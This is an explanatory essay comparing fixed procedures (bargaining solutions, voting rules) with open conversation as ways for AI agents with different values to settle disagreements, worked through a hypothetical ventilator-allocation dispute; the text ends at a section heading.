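# Fixed procedures and learned conversation as ways for AI agents with different values to settle disagreements

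## Two ways for agents with different values to reach a decision

Software agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, increasingly act for people and organisations, and some bargain with other agents. These agents may be value-laden, meaning that they act on a particular ethical outlook, either the one their training produced or that of the person or group they represent. When several value-laden agents have to make one decision, they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do.

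Agents with different values can settle a disagreement in two broad ways. In learned negotiation, they hold an open conversation in natural language, and the quality of the result depends on how developers trained or prompted them. In a structured procedure, such as an auction or a vote, they follow explicit rules, set in advance, for who may speak, what they may propose, how they reach a decision or what binds them afterwards. Most working systems mix the two.

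### A dispute over ventilators

Suppose a hospital expects more patients in respiratory failure than it has ventilators, and three AI agents must choose a rule for allocating the ventilators. Rule X saves the most lives. Rule Y treats the worst-off patients first. Rule Z holds a lottery. The welfare agent U cares about total benefit, the priority agent P cares about the worst off, and the equality agent E cares about giving everyone the same chance. They score the rules as follows.

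| Agent | X: most lives | Y: worst-off first | Z: lottery | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (welfare) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| P (priority) | 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| E (equality) | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The options X, Y and Z are the outcomes the agents could agree on. The last column shows the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if the talks fail.

The scores are made up, but the three rules are close to real ones. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model for comparing eight ways of rationing ventilators, including protocols from New York and Pennsylvania, an unweighted lottery, and first-come, first-served. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier proposals converged on four values: maximising benefits, treating people equally, giving priority to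 the worst off, and rewarding usefulness to others (as with nurses, who can save more patients). It held that no single value was enough. In *Pandemic Justice*, the philosopher Rosamond Rhodes objected that the four values are inconsistent with one another.

Ordinary people also disagree about these principles. In a Jordanian survey, *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, 48.5 percent of 754 respondents chose "sickest first" in one scenario, while the physicians among them split evenly between that principle and a combination of several.

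### Four parts of a negotiation

In automated negotiation, a field that took shape in the 1990s, researchers first chose a protocol and proved what they could about it, then wrote agents to follow it. These agents often used formal message languages, in which a label such as "request" made the sender's intent explicit. Agents built on language models can instead negotiate in ordinary conversation, relying on whatever skill they get from their training and instructions. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare the two traditions and conclude that conversation copes better with complex disputes that are hard to model mathematically, but is less predictable and lacks formal guarantees.

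*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) divides a negotiation into the protocol (the rules of interaction), the negotiation object (the issues on which the agents must agree) and the agents' own decision-making models. Dividing the protocol further gives four questions that apply to any system: where the options come from, who speaks when, how discussion leads to a decision, and what the agents are bound to afterwards. A designer can answer each question with a rule or leave it to the agents' trained behaviour.

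The hospital could present X, Y and Z as a closed menu, or it could let the agents add options. A closed menu can exclude useful compromises. New York State's guidelines, which *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* describes, rank patients by clinical score and use a lottery among those whom no clinical factor can separate. That amounts to X with Z as the tie-breaker. Compared with X alone, Agent U would probably lose little and E would gain something, but agents confined to the menu could not propose it. If the agents can add their own options, however, they may agree on wording without agreeing on what it means. "Worst-off first" could mean the sickest patients or, as Emanuel and colleagues point out, the youngest, who will have had the shortest lives if they die untreated. With a closed menu, somebody has to specify which meaning applies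 before the talks begin.

The agents might take turns speaking in a fixed order, submit proposals at the same time, or speak whenever they have something to add. A fixed order ensures that E can argue for a lottery, but not that U and P will respond to the argument.

Agents can get from a conversation to a decision in several ways. The hospital could use an aggregation rule, such as a vote, to turn the agents' rankings or scores into a single choice, or it could require everyone to accept the decision explicitly. It could also bring in a mediator, a third party that steers the talk, drafts proposals or acts for the agents. In the loosest arrangement, someone reads the transcript afterwards and judges whether the agents agreed.

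Whether an agreement holds after an agent has second thoughts depends partly on whether that agent carries it out. Say P accepts rule X, and a desperately ill patient later loses a ventilator because of it. If the hospital's software applies X automatically, P's second thoughts have no effect. If P operates the machines itself, it may stop following X unless its training makes it keep agreements. Bădică and colleagues describe older multi-agent systems in which monitoring agents could fine or exclude a rule-breaker, whereas language-model agents mostly get their norms from prompts and training.

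Two research systems combine these choices differently. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six language-model agents negotiated over a building project such as an airport, each with secret scores and a minimum it would accept. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas by having two copies of it argue from opposed outlooks. In one sample dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist.

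| Part | Abdelnabi and colleagues | Anantaprayoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Rule: five issues with set choices, 720 possible deals | Left to training: agents propose what they like |
| Turns | Rule: 24 rounds in random order | Rule: strict alternation, at most seven turns |
| Decision | Rule: the project's backer makes a final offer, which needs five of six parties, including the backer and the funder | Another language model judges whether the agents have settled on one concrete plan |
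| Binding | Rule: each party receives its score for the final deal | None: one agent writes up the resolution |

In the airport game, the rules cover all four parts, and training governs only what the agents say and offer within those rules, although both systems look like conversation. Other designs combine the two approaches. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps a fixed set of formal moves and adds free text as a parallel channel. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does much the same for supply-chain contracts, with prose messages alongside offers that a program can check. A designer therefore decides separately for each part how much to rely on talk and how much on procedure.

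### What a procedure can guarantee

The main argument for fixing parts by rule is that rules permit guarantees, which are properties that hold in every case that meets stated assumptions. Four guarantees matter most here, and the ventilator table is enough to define them.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome would be better for one agent and worse for none. X, Y and Z all pass, since each is some agent's favourite and any move away from it would hurt that agent. Failing to agree does not pass, because every option beats it for everyone. Now add a fourth rule, first-come, first-served, and suppose that U, P and E score it 3, 2 and 4. It fails as well, because all three agents would prefer the lottery. Pareto efficiency rules out waste of this sort and is silent on whether X, Y or Z is the fair choice. (Some writers use "efficient" more strictly, for the outcome with the highest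 total score. In the table only X qualifies, with 19 points.)

An outcome is individually rational when it leaves every agent at least as well off as at the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is worth 0 to every agent, the outcomes of all three rules qualify. If E could expect a value of 2 from walking away, Y would no longer qualify, because E values it at 1. Jennings and colleagues also call a protocol individually rational when following its rules is in each participant's interest.

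A procedure is strategy-proof when no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. Suppose the hospital collects scores and adopts the rule with the highest total. Honest reports select X, which P dislikes. If P instead claims to value both X and Z at 0, the totals become 16 for X, 17 for Y and 14 for Z, and P's favourite, Y, wins. Adding up scores is therefore not strategy-proof. Drawing one agent's name at random and adopting its first choice is strategy-proof, because a lie could only hurt the agent whose name was drawn. However, this procedure ignores how strongly the other two agents object, and it could impose Y on E.

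Guaranteed termination means that the process is certain to end. A cap on the number of turns is enough to achieve it. Guaranteed success, as Jennings and colleagues call it, is a stronger property, because it means the process is certain to end in agreement. Their example of a classic two-agent protocol, the monotonic concession protocol, guarantees termination but not success. Both agents make a proposal in every round. If the proposals overlap, they have a deal. Otherwise each agent either concedes something or repeats its last offer, and if neither concedes, the talks end without a deal. If U and P used this protocol on the ventilator rules, they would have to stop soon, because with only three options there are few concessions to make, but they might stop without a deal.

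This protocol offers stronger guarantees only under stronger assumptions about the agents. Under the Zeuthen strategy, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes just enough that the other agent then has more to lose. If both agents follow this strategy, they provably reach a Pareto efficient agreement. However, the number of calculations it requires grows exponentially. The proof also assumes that both agents follow the strategy, but a self-interested agent can do better by abandoning it at the last step.

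Researchers can measure this gap between a theorem and the agents' behaviour in language models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two open Llama models in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid does not affect the price, so no bidder can do better than bidding its true value, which makes the auction strategy-proof. (The result assumes a single item and bidders who measure their gains in money.) Three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Playing the bidder with the highest value, one model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The other bid 90 once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

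This result is consistent with the theorem. Against honest rivals, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so the erratic model gained nothing by bidding dishonestly. But an agent will not necessarily be honest just because honesty is the best policy. The item went to the right bidder in every trial with both models, so an observer who checked only the outcomes would have missed the difference between them.

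A good test record does not guarantee that a model will keep succeeding. A model that fails nearly 10 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in thirty trials out of thirty. The auction experiment used two fairly weak models, so it is better evidence that behaviour can vary between models than of how much it varies. Results for open talk are nearly always averages over test runs. With the best set of prompts for GPT-4, a leading model of its day, 81 percent of airport games ended in a deal acceptable to at least five of the six parties, and 33 percent in a deal acceptable to all six. These figures describe those models, prompts and games, and may change with a new model or a hostile counterpart, whereas a theorem applies as long as its assumptions hold.

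### Why values are harder to settle than prices

A buyer and a seller haggling over a car both measure gains and losses in money. The ventilator agents have no shared unit. U's scores might track expected survivors, P's might track how far a rule helps the sickest, and there is no rate for converting one into the other. If P reported its scores on a scale of 0 to 20, as 6, 20 and 8, its preferences would be the same, but the option with the highest total would change from X to Y. Before a procedure can add up scores, somebody has to decide how much one agent's point is worth against another's, and that is an ethical judgement.

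Money also gives hagglers a way to compensate the loser. If X wins, P might in theory accept a payment, but the payment would do nothing for the patients P was speaking for. Emanuel and colleagues report that no proposal for pandemic rationing endorses allocation by ability to pay. The auction's honesty guarantee also relies on payments, so it does not automatically apply to a dispute over values. The older tradition does include models other than price haggling. According to the seminar notes *Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, the book *Rules of Encounter* by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin assumed agents with no money or other explicit means of transferring benefits. Concessions on other issues can sometimes replace payments, if there are other issues and the agents are willing to trade across them.

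An advantage of open talk is that agents can change each other's scores by arguing, whereas a formula leaves the scores in the table unchanged. U might persuade P that "sickest first" would commit ventilators to patients who will die anyway, and P might then lower its score for Y. Jennings and colleagues saw this as the point of letting agents argue, since changing what the other side finds acceptable can make a deal possible where none existed. They also warned that agents may argue untruthfully, so the listener has to judge how far to believe what it hears. A persuasive agent could also change the scores when its case is bad.

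An agent will not trade on some matters at all. E's score of 1 for Y means that E prefers Y to no agreement. An agent that regarded Y as simply wrong would have to score it below the disagreement point, and then no individually rational procedure could select it. If each of the three agents ruled out the other two's favourites, no option would remain and any such procedure would end without a deal. The hospital would then probably fall back on first-come, first-served, which Walsh and colleagues describe as common practice outside a crisis. Emanuel and colleagues reject that rule for a pandemic, partly because it favours people who live near a hospital. The zeros in the last column of the table therefore don't show that someone has to make an ethical choice about what happens to the patients when the agents cannot agree.

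## What bargaining solutions guarantee

A bargaining solution is a formula that uses the agents' scores and the disagreement point to select one outcome. If the hospital used one, its three agents would not need to talk, because software would compute the outcome from the scores they submitted for rules X, Y and Z. Most voting rules use only rankings, whereas a bargaining solution also uses how strongly each agent prefers one option to another.

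### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. His model has two ingredients: the pairs of scores that the possible agreements would give them, and the pair they get without an agreement. Nash listed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state four of them, which in plain terms are:

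- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of an agent's scores does not change the solution.
- Pareto optimality: the solution is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if the agents' positions are interchangeable, they do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have won does not change the solution.

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four. It chooses the outcome with the highest product of the agents' gains, where each agent's gain is its score minus its disagreement value. The result extends to larger groups in which everyone must agree. In the ventilator dispute, disagreement is worth 0 to every agent, so the gains equal the scores.

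| Rule | U's gain | P's gain | E's gain | Product | Smallest gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: most lives | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 | 3 | 19 |
| Y: worst-off first | 6 | 10 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 17 |
| Z: lottery | 4 | 4 | 10 | 160 | 4 | 18 |

X has the highest product, so Nash's rule selects it.

Multiplying the gains amounts to comparing proportional changes. Moving from Z to X multiplies U's gain by 2.5, P's by 0.75 and E's by 0.6. The product of these factors is 1.125, which is more than 1, so X beats Z. Because the factors are ratios, they stay the same if P reports its scores on a larger scale. The option with the highest sum can change.

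If at least one option gives every agent a gain, the outcome with the highest product of gains is Pareto efficient, because any outcome better for one agent and worse for none would have a higher product. It is also individually rational, provided the software first discards any option that leaves an agent worse off than disagreement. Without that step, two losses would multiply to a positive number. If walking away were worth 5 to both U and P, the lottery would leave each of them a point worse off, yet its product would be −1 × −1 × 10 = 10, the highest of the three.

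*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that an axiom of individual rationality can replace Pareto optimality and still yield Nash's solution. Agents who insist only on gaining something from a deal will therefore also reach an efficient one, if they accept Nash's other three axioms.

### Why the proof needs random draws

Nash's proof assumes that the set of possible score combinations is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two possible combinations is also possible. The score combinations from three separate ventilator rules do not form a convex set, but allowing random draws between the rules makes the set of expected scores convex. If the hospital drew between X and Z with equal odds, U's expected score would be 7, halfway between 10 and 4.

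The gaps matter, for example, when two agents have only two options, one worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the other worth 1 and 2. The product of the agents' values is 2 for both options, and choosing either one violates symmetry by treating interchangeable agents unequally. A fair coin flip between the options gives each agent an expected value of 1.5 and raises the product of expected values to 2.25.

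For two agents, the proof starts by rescaling the scores so that disagreement is worth 0 to both and the outcome with the highest product is worth 1 to each. Convexity then implies that no possible outcome has a total above 2. If one agent could get 3 and the other 0.3, for example, a draw with a 10 percent chance of that outcome and a 90 percent chance of 1 each would give expected scores of 1.2 and 0.93, and their product would exceed the maximum of 1. The next step is to enlarge the set of possible outcomes to include every outcome with a total of 2 or less. This larger set is symmetrical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require a score of 1 each. By the independence axiom, removing the added outcomes doesn't change the choice. Undoing the rescaling doesn't change it either.

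Without draws, the step about the total fails. Choosing X because it has the highest product is still efficient and independent of the agents' scales, but it no longer follows from the axioms that this is the only acceptable method. If the hospital allows draws between X, Y and Z, the highest product is about 216. It comes from a draw that selects X about 42 percent of the time, Y about 24 percent and Z about 33 percent, with expected gains of 7.0 for U, 5.0 for P and 6.1 for E.

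Allowing draws also makes the scores harder to supply. U's score of 6 for Y must mean that U considers Y exactly as good as a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of Z. An agent that regards some option as forbidden may refuse to weigh such odds, and then it has no scores of the required kind.

### Two alternatives to Nash

Many rival solutions keep Nash's other axioms and replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. The case against that axiom is that an agent might reasonably expect more when its best attainable outcome improves, even if nobody would choose that outcome. For two agents, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it in 1975 with a monotonicity axiom, under which an agent should not end up worse off if new agreements raise the most it could get at every level of the other's score.

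The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any individually rational outcome, and makes that fraction as large as possible. When the options are discrete, exact equality is usually impossible, so the natural version picks the option where the smallest fraction any agent gets is largest. Every agent's largest possible gain in the table is 10, so the smallest fractions are 30 percent for X, 10 percent for Y and 40 percent for Z, and the solution selects Z.

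The egalitarian solution equalises the gains themselves. When the agents must choose among separate options, it picks the one whose smallest gain is largest. Here it also selects Z, where every agent gains at least 4. If the hospital allowed random draws, both solutions would give every agent an expected gain of 5.9. U would get about one point less than under the Nash solution's draw, and P would get almost that much more.

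The two solutions agree here only because all three agents use a scale with a best score of 10. If P multiplies its scores by ten, the fractions do not change, but X's smallest gain rises from 3 to 6 and the egalitarian solution switches to X. Equal gains are meaningful only if a point for U is comparable with a point for P, which is the ethical judgement that scale invariance was meant to avoid. Both solutions also need a tie-break, because a version of Z that gave E only 9 would have the same smallest gain as Z, even though E would do worse and no one would do better.

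### How the inputs change the answer

The guarantees hold for whatever scores, options and disagreement values the software receives. A small change to any of these can lead to a different choice, as the next table shows for separate options without draws.

| Change to the original table | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Z | Z | X |
| P multiplies its scores by 10 | X | Z | X | Y |
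| No agreement is worth 2 to P | Z | Z | Z | X |
| No agreement is worth −1 to U | Z | Z | Z | X |
| P reports X as worth 1, not 3 | Z | Z | Z | Z |
| U reports Z as worth 2, not 4 | X | X | X | X |
| A second copy of P joins | Z | Z | Z | Y |
| New rule W is worth 20, 1 and 1 | X | X | Z | W |

If failing to agree is worth 2 to P, its gain from X falls from 3 to 1 and its gain from Z from 4 to 2. The products become 60 for X, 48 for Y and 80 for Z, so Nash's rule switches to Z, the lottery. P values the three rules as it did before, but it does better under the new choice because it has less to lose from a breakdown.

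The hospital's choice of fallback can also eliminate an option. Suppose the fallback is first-come, first-served, which U, P and E scored at 3, 2 and 4. E prefers that to Y, so Y drops out. X still wins under Nash's rule, but only by 14 to 12.

An agent can exploit this dependence by making a breakdown worse for someone else. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier treatment to cases where threats play a role. If P could make a breakdown worth −1 to U instead of 0, the products would be 198 for X and 200 for Z, and P would get Z, which it prefers to X. A hospital that wants to rule out such threats has to control what happens after a breakdown.

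None of the solutions is strategy-proof, so an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its scores. If P reports X as worth 1, the Nash product for X drops to 60 and Z wins, which gives P a true score of 4 instead of 3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution, U can raise its score from 4 to 10 by reporting Z as worth only 2. An agent needs some idea of the other agents' scores to be sure that a lie will help it, but keeping scores private creates other problems for any procedure that depends on honest reports.

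Software agents are easy to duplicate, and copies can change the result. Adding a second P changes the products to 540 for X, 600 for Y and 640 for Z. The hospital can keep the result the same as with one P by giving each agent a weight, which becomes the exponent on its gain, and splitting P's original weight between the two copies.

Rule W illustrates the disagreement about irrelevant alternatives. Only the sum selects W, but including W doubles U's best possible gain. U's gain of 4 from the lottery is then only 20 percent of that maximum, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution switches from Z to X. A designer who adopts that solution has to control who may add options, because an agent could add extreme ones just to make its other gains look small.

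### Reaching a solution by taking turns

The agents can also reach such outcomes by making offers to each other under fixed rules about turns. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, two players divide something worth 1. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. After each refusal they swap roles, and the delay multiplies the value of any later agreement by a discount factor d between 0 and 1.

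Assume both players have the same discount factor d, and call the proposer's share s. A player who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and can expect s then, which is worth ds now. The proposer must therefore offer ds and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − ds, which gives s = 1/(1 + d). When d is 0.5, the first proposer gets two thirds. When d is 0.9, it gets about 53 percent. As the time between offers shrinks, d approaches 1 and each player's share approaches one half, which is Nash's solution for two equally placed players.

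In theory the first offer is accepted, so there is no delay. This prediction assumes that both players know each other's discount factor and reason correctly about every later round. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8 and the more patient player makes the first offer, that player gets about 71 percent of the total. Software agents have no natural impatience, so whoever sets their deadlines or charges them for extra rounds largely determines their discount factors, and therefore the split.

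The model also depends on having two players. With three or more who must all accept, patient players can sustain many splits in equilibrium, so the model no longer predicts a single one. Different rules can restore a link to the Nash solution. Battaglini's *Coalition Formation in Legislative Bargaining* (2019) models a legislature in which one member picks a coalition and negotiates how to divide what it is expected to produce. That member may switch coalitions, but risks losing the role if talks break down. As the delay between offers goes to zero, the division converges to a generalised Nash solution. Battaglini's model also determines which coalition forms.

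The monotonic concession protocol can lead agents to agreement without relying on their impatience, if both follow the Zeuthen strategy. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed deciding who should concede by comparing the highest risk of breakdown that each agent would rationally accept to hold out for its own proposal.

Suppose U and P negotiate without E. U proposes X and P proposes Y. If U gives in, it gets 6 instead of 10, so it should hold out only if the risk of breakdown is below 40 percent. If P gives in, it gets 3 instead of 10, so it can tolerate a risk of up to 70 percent. U has the lower limit, so it must concede. Offering the lottery would not help, because U prefers Y to Z. U therefore accepts Y.

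Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, discussed Zeuthen's theory alongside Nash's, and simple algebra shows how they connect. U has the lower limit because 6/10 is greater than 3/10. Multiplying both sides by 10 × 10 gives 6 × 10 > 10 × 3, so P's proposal has the higher product of the two agents' gains. In general, the agent whose proposal has the lower product concedes, either by making a new offer with a higher product than its opponent's or by accepting the opponent's proposal. With a finite list of options, the product cannot keep rising, so the process ends at the option with the highest product. Ties need a separate rule, since both agents might otherwise refuse to concede.

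This guarantee covers only the agents taking part. Y has the highest product for U and P (60, against 30 for X and 16 for Z), but it is E's worst option. If E had taken part, X would have won.

### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have applied the same mathematics to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the theories as the bargainers and weights each one by the person's credence in it, meaning how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The best option has the highest product of gains, after raising each gain to the power of its theory's credence. The paper mainly compares this method with the most popular approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the results.

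Theories do not literally negotiate, so there is no actual outcome that would follow if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several ways to define the disagreement point instead. One is the worst score each theory could get from the available options, or from the efficient ones. Another is a "random dictator", in which each theory's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The disagreement point could also be set independently of the theories, for example as doing nothing.

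These stand-ins give very different answers in the ventilator case. If the stand-in is each agent's worst score (4 for U, 3 for P and 1 for E), every rule leaves one agent with no gain, so all three products are 0. If the hospital allows draws, Nash's rule gives X about a 52 percent chance, Y 39 percent and Z 9 percent. A random dictator with equal weights, used as the stand-in, is worth about 6.7 to U and 5.7 to each of P and E. No single rule gives all three agents that much, and no draw improves on it for one agent without hurting another, so the agents would keep the random dictator.

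Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a disagreement point that fits divisible resources. They divide a person's money among theories in proportion to the person's credence in each, and each share is spent as its theory recommends. A deal is possible only if it scores better on both theories than this separate spending does. In one of their examples, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. If half her money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 on both, and Nash's rule selects that option.

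The ventilator agents could start from a similar division. Each would allocate a third of the machines by its preferred rule, unless they found an arrangement that all three liked better. This would work in a hospital with many ventilators, but a choice that cannot be divided needs another fallback. AI agents have an advantage over moral theories here, because a breakdown in their negotiations has real consequences that their operators can specify in advance.

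Bargaining attracts many philosophers because it avoids putting moral theories on a common scale, since Nash's rule gives the same answer whatever units each theory uses. However, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) argue in *Intuitions of Compromise* that bargaining still compares the theories when it chooses between Pareto efficient outcomes.

Nobody has to supply an exchange rate between the parties' points before using Nash's rule, but the rule implies one. When the parties have equal weight, it treats a 1 percent change in one party's gain as being as important as a 1 percent change in another's. In the original ventilator case, the rule selects a draw in which U gains 7.0 points and P gains 5.0. At that draw, one extra point for P counts as much as 1.4 extra points for U. The rate depends on the fallback and the available options, so parties who disagree about whose points should count for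 more can end up disagreeing about those inputs instead.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the result can depend on whether related choices are settled separately or together. In their example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between donating to reduce the risk of human extinction and donating to local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to the donation and a common-sense theory that gives most weight to the killing. Under Nash's rule, she should flip a coin for each choice if she makes them separately, but let the two die and donate to reduce extinction risk if she makes them together. That combination scores 9 under each theory, on a scale from −10 to 10, whereas two separate coin flips have an expected score of 0 under each.

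This gives agents with several disputes a reason to negotiate over them as a package, since each agent can give way on the disputes it cares less about. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless count it as a defect, because considering every choice at once is impractical and any smaller package seems arbitrary.

They also object to how Nash's rule treats random draws. If a donor's theories disagree about two charities and value money in proportion to the amount given, the rule can recommend splitting the budget, but it rates a suitably weighted coin flip for the whole budget just as highly. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin flip. An agent that accepts Nash's solution to the ventilator dispute likewise has to treat a 42 percent chance of getting its favourite rule as a real concession, even after it loses the draw.

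They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which sets the exchange rate between theories by the spread of each theory's scores. Bargaining is somewhat better at preventing a theory with a tiny credence from determining the choice just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. This can still happen, though, because a theory with a high credence has a weak bargaining position if it has far more to lose from disagreement.

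### Whether people favour the sum or the product

The axioms support Nash's rule only for those who find them persuasive, so it also matters which outcomes people regard as good compromises. Moore and colleagues asked participants in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would affect three equally large groups, by cutting waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or by lengthening lives.

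In one scenario, one proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the other two. Another cut it by 51 dollars for all three groups. The first proposal has the higher sum of savings, 203 dollars against 153, but the product of the savings is about 13 times as high under the second.

The main experiment used benefits of 1, 51 or 101. Maximising the sum and maximising the product lead to different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios that these values allow, and the researchers sampled 18 of them. Each participant saw a bar chart whose area corresponded to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume corresponded to the product, both charts, or neither. Each condition produced 216 responses to scenarios where the two rules led to different proposals and 132 to scenarios where they led to the same one.

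| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

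Random guessing would give 33 percent in every cell. The product did best even with the area chart, which should have helped the sum, so the charts probably did not create the preference. But without charts, people often missed the proposal that was best under both rules, which suggests many found the raw numbers hard to use. The participants were unusually good at the task, since only 646 of 3,239 people passed the qualifying test.

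The experiment is better evidence against the plain sum than for Nash's exact formula. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. But at two moderate settings of the penalty, the penalised sum and the product picked the same option in every scenario tested, so the experiment could not show which of them people prefer. Participants may just dislike leaving one group with almost nothing.

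The groups in each scenario also measured their benefits in the same unit, such as dollars or days, so the experiment does not show how people would settle a conflict like the one between U, P and E, who have no common unit. The participants also judged as outsiders with nothing at stake.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models. When the sum and product rules selected different proposals, GPT-4 favoured the product even more than the human participants did. When both rules selected the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if the prompt described the product calculation, although it did better in a separate set of scenarios with more varied numbers. It could usually identify the proposal with the largest sum or product when asked directly, so being able to calculate a solution did not ensure that the model used it when asked for a compromise.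 A designer who wanted Nash's solution from such a model would have to calculate it outside the conversation or train the model to choose it.

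## What voting rules guarantee

Most voting rules use only rankings, so the scale an agent uses to score the options doesn't affect the result. P gains no votes by scoring from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. This makes voting attractive when agents' values have no common scale.

Voting rules that ignore the size of scores also limit the influence of agents with extreme scores. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has a 50 percent chance of containing four people. The robot has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has 1 percent credence in a duty-based theory, which scores the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000. Weighted by credence, the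 totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room even though it has only 1 percent credence in the theory that favors it. If the theories voted in proportion to credence, the left room would win by 99 to 1.

But a vote counts a slight preference and an intense one equally. Szabo and colleagues keep the scores but choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median, which also sends the robot left. However, their method assumes the theories' scores are comparable.

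### A cycle in the ventilator dispute

The scores in the ventilator table give these rankings.

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (welfare) | X: most lives | Y: worst-off first | Z: lottery |
| P (priority) | Y: worst-off first | Z: lottery | X: most lives |
| E (equality) | Z: lottery | X: most lives | Y: worst-off first |

U and E prefer X to Y, U and P prefer Y to Z, and P and E prefer Z to X. In pairwise majority votes, X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two of the three agents would prefer the same alternative.

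Voting in stages would produce a winner, but the order of the votes would determine which one. If X faces Y first and the winner faces Z, Z wins. If Y faces Z first, X wins, and if X faces Z first, Y wins.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third place. Each option gets 3 points. No other rule could break this tie while treating the agents alike and the options alike. Replacing X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X on every ballot produces the same three ballots, cast by different agents, so nothing in them favours one option. The hospital would need a tie-break from outside the vote, such as a random draw or a default.

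### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that combine the rankings of two or more agents, over three or more options, into one group ranking. The number of agents must be finite. Ties are allowed, but every ranking must be complete and consistent, so that an agent or group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

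- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if every agent prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each agent ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

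Arrow's independence condition differs from Nash's axiom of the same name, which concerns what happens to the chosen outcome when unchosen options disappear.

The ventilator dispute proves the theorem for rules that treat all agents alike and all options alike. Independence requires such a rule to handle every two-to-one split the same way. Siding with the majority gives the cycle and siding with the minority reverses it, so these splits must be ties. U, P and E scored another option, first-come, first-served, at 3, 2 and 4. U and P prefer Y to this option and E does not, so it ties with Y. Since Y ties with X, first-come, first-served must also tie with X. But all three agents prefer X to first-come, first-served, so the Pareto condition requires X to rank higher. Arrow showed that treating agents or options unequally does not help unless one agent becomes a dictator.

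In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when agents give scores instead of rankings, if those scores have no common unit or zero point. Nash's bargaining rule also uses scores, but it avoids the theorem by measuring each score from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the agents fail to agree.

### Why agents may vote dishonestly

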